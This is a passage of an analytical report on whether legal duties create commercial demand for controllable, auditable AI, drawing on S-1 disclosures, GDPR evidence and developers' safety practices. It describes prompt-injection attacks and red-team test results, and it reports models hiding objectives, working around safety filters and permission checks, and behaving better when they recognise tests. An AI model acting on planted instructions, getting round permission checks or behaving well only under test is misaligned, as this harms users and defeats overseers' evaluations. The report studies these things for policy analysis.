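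Other disclosures are weaker evidence than they first appear. Franzen reports that the contracts exposing Anthropic to unlimited liability for certain claims are with outside evaluators of its models, so they don't show that customers have won better terms. The Federal Trade Commission's October demand for information about privacy, consumer protection and product safety doesn't establish that Anthropic broke any law. Almazora (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that this demand became public while Anthropic was expanding its sales to financial advisers.

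Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that, for some buyers, "control" may mean fewer restrictions from the developer rather than more safeguards. Anthropic refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government objected to these limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

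Anthropic also said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Auditable models may therefore become more expensive to build just as more customers ask for them.

Companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. Anthropic's disclosures show what its lawyers think could happen, but not how much the company expects it to cost.

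### What buyers say and what they buy

Surveys such as Futurum's suggest that business buyers care about legal risk, but they don't measure how much more buyers would pay, or how much capability they would give up, for an auditable model. A chief information officer can name compliance as a barrier and still choose the model that writes the best code, then buy a governance platform. A more useful survey would have buyers choose between pairs of models that differ in price, error rate and audit evidence.

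Customers' purchases suggest that they value ability. Models that Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica, who concludes that customers move quickly to newer models. Older models brought in less than $3.4 billion in the quarter. Demand for version pinning could be larger than that, since a bank that pinned a model released in June would count as buying a new one. But most spending clearly goes to models less than a year old.

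Sales figures can understate demand for auditable models, because customers can't buy one if no developer offers it. Customers may also switch to a new model because it is cheaper or more reliable, not only because it is more capable.

Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) partly to models that compared badly with rivals' and also mentions data-retention issues with Claude Fable. If those issues reduced Anthropic's sales, buyers care about more than performance. But Anthropic could change how long it keeps customers' data without retraining a model.

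### A rough estimate

The yearly value to Anthropic of making its models auditable can be written as:

*D = R × b × u × g + F*

Here *R* is yearly revenue, *b* is the share from regulated buyers such as banks and hospitals, and *u* is the share of those buyers' use that the relevant legal duties cover. The term *g* is the developer's extra revenue from that use, through higher prices or sales it would otherwise lose, and *F* is the expected fines and damages that an auditable model would avoid.

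Only *R* comes from the accounts. PitchBook (2026) put businesses at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, which is a rough ceiling for *b*. The true share is probably much lower, because software companies and many other businesses face few rules on how they use AI. A quarter is a guess, and anything from 10% to 40% seems possible.

The value of *u* is just as uncertain. A bank's programmers may use a model far more than its loan department does, and rules on explaining loan decisions don't apply to most of the code they write.

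For *F*, the middle estimate assumes that an auditable model lowers the yearly chance of a maximum EU fine, about $2 billion, by two percentage points, and the chance of a loss as large as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement by five points. The low estimate assumes reductions a tenth as large, and the high estimate assumes reductions five times as large.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
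| Regulated buyers' share of revenue (*b*) | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Share of their use under the duties (*u*) | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Extra revenue from that use (*g*) | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Gain from customers, $ million | 13.6 | 340 | 4,080 |
| Avoided fines and damages (*F*), $ million | 11.6 | 116 | 579 |
| Total, $ million a year | 25.2 | 456 | 4,659 |
| Total as a share of revenue | 0.04% | 0.7% | 6.9% |

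The high total is about 185 times the low one, so the estimate is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting an amount. Even the middle figure includes all the gains from auditability, as if the developer had to supply it, although logs and scorecards will satisfy many of the duties.

### What falling behind would cost

Making a model auditable could delay its release or make it less capable. Anthropic earns about $4.5 billion a month from recent models. If a month's delay sent 10% of that revenue to rivals, Anthropic would lose $450 million, almost exactly the middle estimate of annual demand. At that rate, the low estimate equals the revenue lost in less than two days of delay, and the high estimate equals the revenue lost in about ten months.

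The 10% is also a guess. If 30% of the spending went to rivals, the middle estimate would cover only ten days. Usage-based sales made up 80% of first-half revenue, and Lorica writes that many large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a long contract to end. Some of them might not return. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic sees a risk to customer relationships if it delays or withholds a model for more testing.

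Anthropic has other reasons to fear falling behind. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, total about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic as claiming in its S-1 that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

For auditability to be worth a two-month delay, the total would have to reach about $900 million. Changing one input in the middle estimate at a time, any of these would be enough:

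- Regulated buyers provide 58% of revenue instead of 25%.
- The duties cover 46% of their use instead of 20%.
- An auditable model brings in 23% more from that use instead of 10%.

The second change seems most likely over time, because agents could take over much more of the work the law regulates. The third could happen suddenly. If regulators barred banks and hospitals from using an opaque model for regulated work, a developer without an auditable one would lose all $3.4 billion of that revenue in the middle case. Avoiding that loss would be worth almost eight months of delay. Regulators have so far moved the other way. American bank regulators, for example, left generative AI out of their validation guidance.

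Large damages could also increase demand for safer training. If it lowered the yearly chance of a settlement like Meta's $18 billion by ten percentage points, it would save an expected $1.8 billion a year, enough to offset a four-month delay in releasing a model. The risk of damages matters more for OpenAI because of the lawsuits over ChatGPT. But parental controls and filters might reduce the same risk without a delay.

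### What the money could still pay for

Comparing demand for controllable and auditable AI with total revenue can make that demand look less useful than it is, because a developer doesn't have to give up $68 billion to make its models easier to inspect. If the work causes no delay and leaves the model just as capable, the developer only has to recover the cost of the work.

Anthropic spent roughly $1.2 million a year per employee in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $456 million would pay for about 380 people, enough for a large interpretability group. The same sum would cover about 2.5% of Anthropic's computing costs at the first-half rate. Regulated demand could therefore plausibly pay for better tools to inspect a finished model, even if it couldn't lead the developer to sell a less capable one.

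Closer inspection can also cost a developer revenue. Lorica reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. At the third-quarter rate, that is $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year, at least seven times the middle estimate. A developer that monitors its models more closely may have to turn away some such customers sooner.

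Investors may also respond to legal risk more strongly than customers do. Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If worries about an accident lowered the price by 1%, Anthropic would raise about $590 million less. It would lose that money once rather than every year, and good publicity might prevent the loss as well as a better model would.

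Anthropic might also accept costs that are not worthwhile by this calculation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. If Anthropic delays a model for that reason, the delay is evidence of its own aims, not of demand from regulated buyers.

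### A minimum standard or a continuing premium

The same sum of money can have very different effects depending on what buyers pay for. Suppose an auditor scores models from 0 to 100 by how many of their decisions the auditor can verify. A developer's model scores 50, and raising its score costs $1 million for the first point, $2 million for the second, $3 million for the third, and so on.

| What buyers want | What the developer does | Cost of the improvement |
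|---|---|---|
| They will spend $300 million, but only if the score is at least 70 | Stops at 70 | $210 million |
| They will spend $300 million, but only if the score is at least 75 | Stays at 50 | None, because reaching 75 would cost $325 million |
| They will pay $30 million for every extra point | Continues to 80 | $465 million |

Buyers who set a minimum standard give a developer no reason to exceed it, and if they set it slightly too high, the developer gives up on selling to them. Once every developer meets the standard, buyers stop paying extra for it, but developers still have to meet it to sell to them. Buyers who pay for each improvement give the developer a reason to keep improving until the next improvement costs more than they will pay.

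Most legal duties that affect regulated buyers work like minimum standards. A hiring tool either meets the EU AI Act's requirements or doesn't, and a medical device that beats the FDA's threshold by ten points gets the same permission as one that just reaches it. Negligence law works in much the same way, since a developer that takes due care owes nothing. Under strict liability, however, each further reduction in accidents saves the developer money. Insurers could also reward each improvement by charging less, but a better model may save a company little once it has backups and approval steps.

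Some minimum standards rise over time, such as the EU Code of Practice's standard for evaluations and the state-of-the-art defence in the Product Liability Directive. These rules can keep developers improving even if no customer pays extra, as long as research keeps advancing and regulators or courts notice when a developer falls behind.

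## What the GDPR changed in engineering and what it did not

Most of the legal duties that could create demand for auditable AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, has governed how companies handle personal data (information about identifiable people) since 25 May 2018. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Researchers have since measured how much data companies stored, which suppliers they dropped, which products disappeared, and what websites did when visitors refused tracking.

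### Duties that could have changed software

Suppose an online travel agency stores records of its customers' searches and bookings, and uses a model to decide who may pay in instalments. Several parts of the GDPR could affect how its engineers build the system.

| Duty | What it requires | A possible change in engineering | A cheaper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection by design (Article 25) | Build safeguards into the system | Store names separately from bookings | Write an assessment defending the existing design |
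| Minimisation (Article 5) | Use only the data needed for a stated purpose | Stop recording searches that lead to no booking | Describe the purpose more broadly, which a regulator may reject |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete a person's data on request, with exceptions | Build a tool that finds every copy | Have staff delete records by hand |
| Automated decisions (Articles 13–15 and 22) | Give meaningful information about the logic, and limit decisions made without a human | Use a model simple enough to explain | Have an employee make the decision |

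Article 25 requires "appropriate" measures, given the state of the art, the cost and the risks. It sets no performance level that an engineer could test for, and the AI Act's robustness requirement has the same weakness.

### Companies stored less data

The strongest evidence of changed engineering comes from cloud computing. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used a large cloud provider's records on about 37,000 companies. They compared companies that used data centres only in Europe with companies that used them only in the United States, matching them by industry and earlier usage. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. Two years after it took effect, the European group stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than it would have if its usage had changed at the same rate as the American group's.

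The results were similar when the researchers excluded companies with several cloud providers, so they probably aren't explained by companies moving their data elsewhere. The results also changed little when the researchers excluded companies that used the provider's web services, which suggests that the law affected more than websites.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data. But data is a small part of most companies' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.6% in software and 0.1% in manufacturing. A software company with €10 million in yearly production costs would pay about €62,000 more. A legal duty can therefore change engineering without raising total costs much, if it makes one input more expensive and engineers can use less of it.

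The records don't show what the companies stopped storing. Some may have redesigned their systems to collect less, while others may have deleted old backups. Some of the missing data could be logs that an auditor would want.

### Websites dropped suppliers and then took them back

Websites also changed quickly, but most of the change didn't last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018, visiting each as if from France. They counted the outside companies that each site used for advertising, measuring its audience and similar services. A week after the GDPR took effect, the count had fallen by 15%. By the end of the year it was back to its earlier level, although the number of advertising companies was still 6% lower than before.

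Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17% in the first week after the GDPR took effect. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google gained market share while most suppliers lost it. Website owners worried about legal risk may have trusted large suppliers to comply, or they may have just preferred those suppliers' products.

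The rebound is hard to interpret because Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group. Websites had been adding suppliers for over a decade, so the count might have been higher by December without the GDPR. But *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy laws, also reports no significant long-term fall in websites' use of outside technology and no significant change in tracking by apps.

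Weak enforcement is one likely reason. As Johnson and colleagues note, regulators imposed no precedent-setting fines on this industry until December 2020, when France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. In a survey that year, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed.

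When people did refuse tracking, companies didn't necessarily have to redesign anything. *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studied a company that predicts whether visitors to travel websites will buy, comparing its data from European countries with its data from countries outside the GDPR. The company saw 12.5% fewer cookies under the GDPR, but the people who remained were 8% easier to track over time.

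The second result probably arose because some privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies, which made each visit look like a new person. Suppose a site sees 100 identifiers in one week, and 50 of them return the next week. If ten of the other 50 belonged to one person who kept deleting cookies, and that person now refuses tracking, the site sees 90 identifiers, of which 50 return. The share that returns rises from 50% to 56%, although the site tracks nobody new. The company's purchase predictions did not become significantly worse, so it had little reason to change its model.

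### Consent banners

Consent banners are the most visible result of the GDPR. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used banner software from one of the five leading suppliers. They checked three minimum conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting it, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

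Websites had a financial reason to break the rules. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that the price of an advertisement falls by about half without a cookie. In an experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page of the consent notice raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Cookie banners improved as regulators became more specific. In January 2022, France's regulator announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more effort than accepting them. Google then changed its banner across the EU. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) traced the wider trend using archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. The compliance rate, based on whether a banner offered a "reject all" button, rose from 3%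 in 2018 to 31% in 2024. It was higher in countries where regulators gave clearer guidance and took stronger action. The study's software missed nearly half the banners that a manual check found, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Buying compliance software did not ensure compliance. Dimova and colleagues found a reject button on 55% of pages using one popular banner supplier and 13% of pages using another. They credit website owners with most of the improvement. AI governance platforms could produce similarly uneven results, since their buyers also choose the settings.

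A reject button also doesn't prove that a website stops tracking. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an audit of 97,000 European websites, in which 65% of those with a reject option still set advertising or analytics cookies after a visitor refused. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) examined 251 websites that used consent software and let visitors withdraw consent. After a withdrawal, almost half either still recorded the visitor as consenting or didn't inform companies that they had told about the consent.

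### What programmers did

*An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) compared 15,731 proposed code changes that mentioned the GDPR with 15,731 that didn't, from the same open-source projects. The typical GDPR change added 57 lines of code, compared with 19 for the others. So the law led programmers to write code, but some of that code only displayed a cookie banner.

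In a survey of 56 open-source developers, 41 said the GDPR had affected their work. One said system designs now allow for removing personal data later. Another said the law had drawn attention to logging and access restrictions that the team "had not considered before". Ten named vague requirements as the biggest difficulty, and four named erasure. Most respondents came from Twitter and Reddit, so they may not be typical.

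Even professional programmers may not know what the law requires of their code. *"Sorry for bugging you so much." Exploring Developers' Behavior Towards Privacy-Compliant Implementation* (2025) describes a study in which 30 professional programmers worked on a health app for more than three hours on average. Many showed little awareness of privacy and were reluctant to bother the experts available to them. When they did consult an expert, they mostly wanted to confirm that finished work complied.

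Much of the money went on compliance work. Surveys collected by Demirer and colleagues put the cost at from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest, and between a fifth and a half of that went on staff. The GDPR also created customers for specialist suppliers. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-related suppliers more than doubled in 2018, while their use of every other category of supplier fell at first.

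### Apps that disappeared

A company can also respond to a legal duty by withdrawing its product. Hundreds of websites blocked European visitors when the GDPR took effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) argues that the law did much more damage to mobile apps, based on data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

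Critics reply that Google was removing old and low-quality apps at the same time. Its store lost more than 100,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not drop comparably.

The evidence doesn't settle whether apps disappeared because of the GDPR or because Google was removing outdated ones. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as apps that asked for none, which suggests the GDPR played a role. But the apps that disappeared had also received fewer updates, as one would expect if Google was removing outdated ones. Developers outside Europe lost apps at similar rates to those inside it. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law had effects worldwide, but Google could have produced the same pattern by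 removing outdated apps worldwide.

The fall in app launches is better evidence, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's policies did not apply. Developers' accounts suggest a smaller effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

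The surviving app market became only slightly more private. The share of new apps requesting at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, but it had already been falling before the GDPR. After accounting for that trend, the GDPR reduced the share by an estimated 2.3 percentage points.

### Explanation and erasure in trained models

The GDPR's duties on automated decisions come closest to a demand for interpretability, but the EU's Court of Justice didn't clarify them until February 2025, almost seven years after the law took effect. The case concerned an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the customer could understand. Providing a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different personal data would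 have changed the result might be. A company can often work that out by changing a model's inputs, without examining its internal workings.

Erasure is harder, because deleting someone's record from a database doesn't remove what a model learned from it. Researchers in *machine unlearning* are trying to solve this problem. Cao and Yang proposed the idea in 2015, before the EU adopted the GDPR, but many later researchers cite the right to erasure as a main reason for their work.

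In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a well-known method that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. To erase a record, the company retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal parts, one request takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. But if the company handles 100 requests together and the records are spread randomly across the parts, it will usually have to retrain all 20 models. The method is also poorly suited to frontier models, because a model trained on a twentieth of the data would be much weaker.

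Other methods train a finished model further so that it behaves as if certain information had been removed. These methods take less computation but are less reliable. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues showed that training on just ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous knowledge that one such method had supposedly removed.

Little public evidence suggests that frontier developers use unlearning to answer erasure requests. When Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access with fuller privacy notices, an age check, and forms for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It also let people ask it to erase false statements about themselves, but said that correcting the statements was technically impossible.

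The GDPR has affected which data some models are trained on. In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts at the request of Ireland's regulator. Meta began the training in May 2025, after offering users a way to object. The regulator's request concerned whose data Meta used and didn't require the model to be easier to explain or control.

### Car emissions and the catalytic converter

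Johnson and colleagues contrast privacy rules with vehicle emission limits because compliance with privacy rules can be subjective and hard to observe. American emission limits in the 1970s show that a measurable rule can be effective.

In 1970 Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the new limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, measured in a standard driving test. A manufacturer could not sell a model without the agency's certificate, and each illegal car could bring a fine of up to $10,000.

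Engineers already knew about catalytic converters, which pass exhaust over metals such as platinum to turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. But the lead in petrol ruined them, so the EPA also required many petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Most new American cars had a converter by the 1975 model year. The law limited emissions without requiring a particular method, and Honda showed that its redesigned engine could meet the original limits without a converter.

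The deadline slipped here too, after manufacturers said they couldn't meet it. The full limits for these two pollutants did not take effect until the early 1980s, but the EPA set interim limits for 1975 strict enough to make most manufacturers install converters. The EU set no interim standard when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

### What this suggests for AI

Specificity explains part of the contrast, but the rule on reject buttons was specific too, and what regulators measured matters more. The EPA measured the pollution itself, while an inspector who checks only for a reject button doesn't learn whether tracking stops. Similarly, a rule that an AI agent must have a stop button could lead a vendor to add one without making the agent more controllable. A rule that the agent must stop within two seconds in 999 of 1,000 trials would be harder to satisfy with a superficial change.

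Even that rule might not change how developers train their models, because a vendor would use software outside the model if it could cut off the agent just as reliably. The catalytic converter is also closer to a guardrail than to a training change, since it cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine.

The comparison with cars is weakest on measurement. Regulators could measure carbon monoxide in grams, and a working technology was within reach. Researchers have no comparable unit for interpretability, and a strict limit that nobody could meet might lead developers to withdraw products instead of improving them. Tests can also mislead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI model may learn to recognise a test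 without anyone programming it to, so regulators would also need to measure its behaviour in ordinary use.

The GDPR's results may understate what rules for frontier developers could achieve. The GDPR applies to millions of organisations, many of which earn money from the tracking it restricts, and most of the studies cover its first two years, when enforcement was weakest. The EU's AI Office has only a handful of frontier developers to watch, and many of their customers want reliable models anyway. But making a model easier to inspect may take months of research and might still fail, whereas a website can add a reject button in a day.

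## What frontier developers have trained, sold and published

If legal duties already make it worthwhile to build controllable and auditable AI, frontier developers' actions in 2025 and 2026 should show some sign of it. Apart from the changes to ChatGPT that followed lawsuits, the clearest changes in training are that developers have trained AI agents to follow the right person's instructions and to ignore instructions that strangers plant. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, who want to look careful to customers, regulators and investors.

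### Training models to rank instructions

A model often receives instructions from several sources. In the lending example, the developer sets general safety rules, the bank explains how to assess applications, a loan officer types a question, and a payslip may also contain instructions. An *instruction hierarchy* determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow such a hierarchy.

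Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order that OpenAI now uses. Its own instructions come first, followed by those of the company that built the application, then the user's, and finally anything the model reads through a tool, such as a web page. Let *B₀* be the set of all possible responses, and *Cᵢ* the responses that source *i* would accept, counting down from the top. Then:

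*Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ* if any response satisfies both, and *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁* if none does.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the bank requires answers in English, the loan officer can have the model use bullet points but not answer in French.

The formula applies only when instructions conflict. If the bank never said how to choose between approval and refusal, a payslip containing the words "approve this loan" would not conflict with any of the bank's instructions. The model must therefore also treat the payslip as evidence rather than as an order, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as a related property.

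Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, in four steps:

1. They prepared simple high-ranked rules, such as never revealing a PIN, each with a short program that checks whether an answer obeys the rule.
2. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote a lower-ranked message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tried the message out and revised it several times.
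3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final message repeatedly. The program marked each answer, and training made passing answers more likely.
4. Some tasks only looked forbidden, such as repeating a password that wasn't secret. Refusing these counted as a failure, so the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
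| Attack tasks in which human testers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden instructions resisted, OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Wins against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human testers could earn a bonus for each success, so the fall in their success rate is good evidence that the training worked. The last two rows show the training's drawbacks. A developer that sells agents to businesses would probably accept them, though one that cared only about pleasing chat users might not.

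Guo and colleagues also added safeguards around the model. Before the training, several made the model more robust with little loss of ability. Afterwards, they reduced its abilities more, and some made it less robust. Improving the model therefore made most guardrails less useful in this experiment. One exception was a second check on each answer, which cut the human testers' success rate further, from 11.7% to 7.1%.

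Researchers are still finding gaps in instruction hierarchy training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) argues that training sets neglect cases in which two sources ask for entirely different tasks. Training on artificial examples of such conflicts made models follow the hierarchy better in realistic situations too.

A model that ranks instructions well is more controllable for the bank, because customers can't get it to break the bank's rules, but it won't necessarily stop when told to or accept correction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. At a rate just below that, ten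 million completions would include almost 1,000 cases.

### Resisting hidden instructions

The same system card has the most detailed recent figures on *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in text that an AI will read, like the white text in the payslip. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email and send it to a thousand inboxes, where agents would read it when summarising the messages.

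The security company Gray Swan built a test of this with British and American government institutes and several developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
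| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best rival model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. If the single-attempt rates held in practice, sending the email to a thousand inboxes would compromise about six agents if they all ran Fable 5, or about one if they all ran Fable 5.1.

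Most of this resistance probably comes from training. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without the filters that Anthropic uses to detect hidden instructions. Anthropic's general filters stayed on and sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, but attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered.

Anthropic then adds two filters in many of its products, one that inspects incoming content for planted instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. VentureBeat reported that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter. In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed even without safeguards.

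An attacker who targeted Fable 5.1 specifically might do better than Gray Swan's figures suggest. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks designed for a particular model work better against it. An outside company ran the test, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic has since released a newer model, Fable 5.2, which these figures don't cover.

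Independent tests of a related kind of attack also show improvement. The UK government reported that its AI Security Institute needed several hours to find a general way around a newer model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies.

### Who keeps the logs

OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers export employees' conversations to the archiving and search software that compliance departments use. OpenAI introduced this in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, partly for regulated industries. OpenAI also offers control over how long it keeps data "to help you stay compliant" (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*).

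Many customers, however, want *zero data retention*, which means the developer doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. This reduces the risk that leaks or lawsuits against the developer will expose confidential material. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' chats. Dataconomy reported that the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements.

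On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Eligible customers could still get zero retention, but only on earlier models. Mowshowitz's remark about data retention and Anthropic's slower growth suggests that some customers refused the new terms.

Anthropic's reason for requiring data logs was that an attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

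OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero data retention. It also previewed a system that looks for suspicious patterns across requests. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

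Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced a similar design. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can hold the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems search the logs for misuse and send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, Anthropic had been developing the option with highly regulated customers for months. OpenAI's preview therefore didn't start the project, though it may have hastened the announcement.

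Regulated buyers influenced this product. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every U.S. bank designated as globally systemically important. Many of these customers operate under rules about who may see legal, financial or medical information. One wrote that the safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and they wrote before the product was widely available, so their comments are better evidence of interest than of use.

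Anthropic doesn't charge for the new options. Like version pinning, they help it keep sales without retraining the model or changing its behaviour. They improve auditability mainly for the customer, and a bank that discovers its own agent breaking into a system may not want anyone else to know. If the bank uses the model in a high-risk system, the AI Act will also require it to keep logs for at least six months, much longer than Anthropic's 30 days.

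### Interpretability before release and for sale

Most funding for interpretability seems to come from developers' research budgets, philanthropists and investors rather than from customers who need explanations. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. It has worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on a tool that uses a model's internal signals to detect personal information in messages. Privacy law may have contributed to demand for the tool, but it works as a guardrail and doesn't explain a frontier model's decisions.

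Anthropic has used interpretability in pre-release safety assessments of its models. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025, its researchers found internal signals associated with the model recognising that it was in a test. When they suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good behaviour in tests had therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The researchers couldn't have established this as directly from the model's answers alone.

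The Fable 5.1 system card also includes an analysis of the model's internals, done to check whether Anthropic's other alignment tests are reliable. This analysis takes up about four of the card's more than 200 pages. Anthropic thus uses interpretability in its assessment, but relies much more on observing what the model does.

Some research has been discouraging. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to a popular method for finding features inside models after a simpler technique proved better at detecting harmful requests. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes training a small model with most of its weights forced to zero. This made the model's workings much easier to trace, but the researchers estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary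 models of the same ability. Regulated demand for auditable models couldn't pay for that in a frontier model, even at the high estimate of about 7% of Anthropic's revenue.

### Whether the law caused these changes

If a law caused a change, the change might follow a legal deadline or appear only where the law applies, or the company might say it made the change to comply. The case that the law caused it is weaker if ordinary buyers wanted the change anyway.

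| Change | Followed a legal date? | Limited to some jurisdictions? | Does the company credit law? | Useful to ordinary buyers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking instructions | No | No sign of it | No, it cites security | Yes |
| Resisting hidden instructions | Possibly, but the link is weak | No sign of it | No, it cites the risk to agents | Yes |
| Logs in customers' own clouds | No, it followed Anthropic's retention rule | No sign of it | Partly, through regulated customers | Yes |
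| Evaluation by outsiders | Yes, though the practice is older | No sign of it | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Interpretability in safety assessments | Possibly, though the research is older | No sign of it | Not clearly | Only indirectly |

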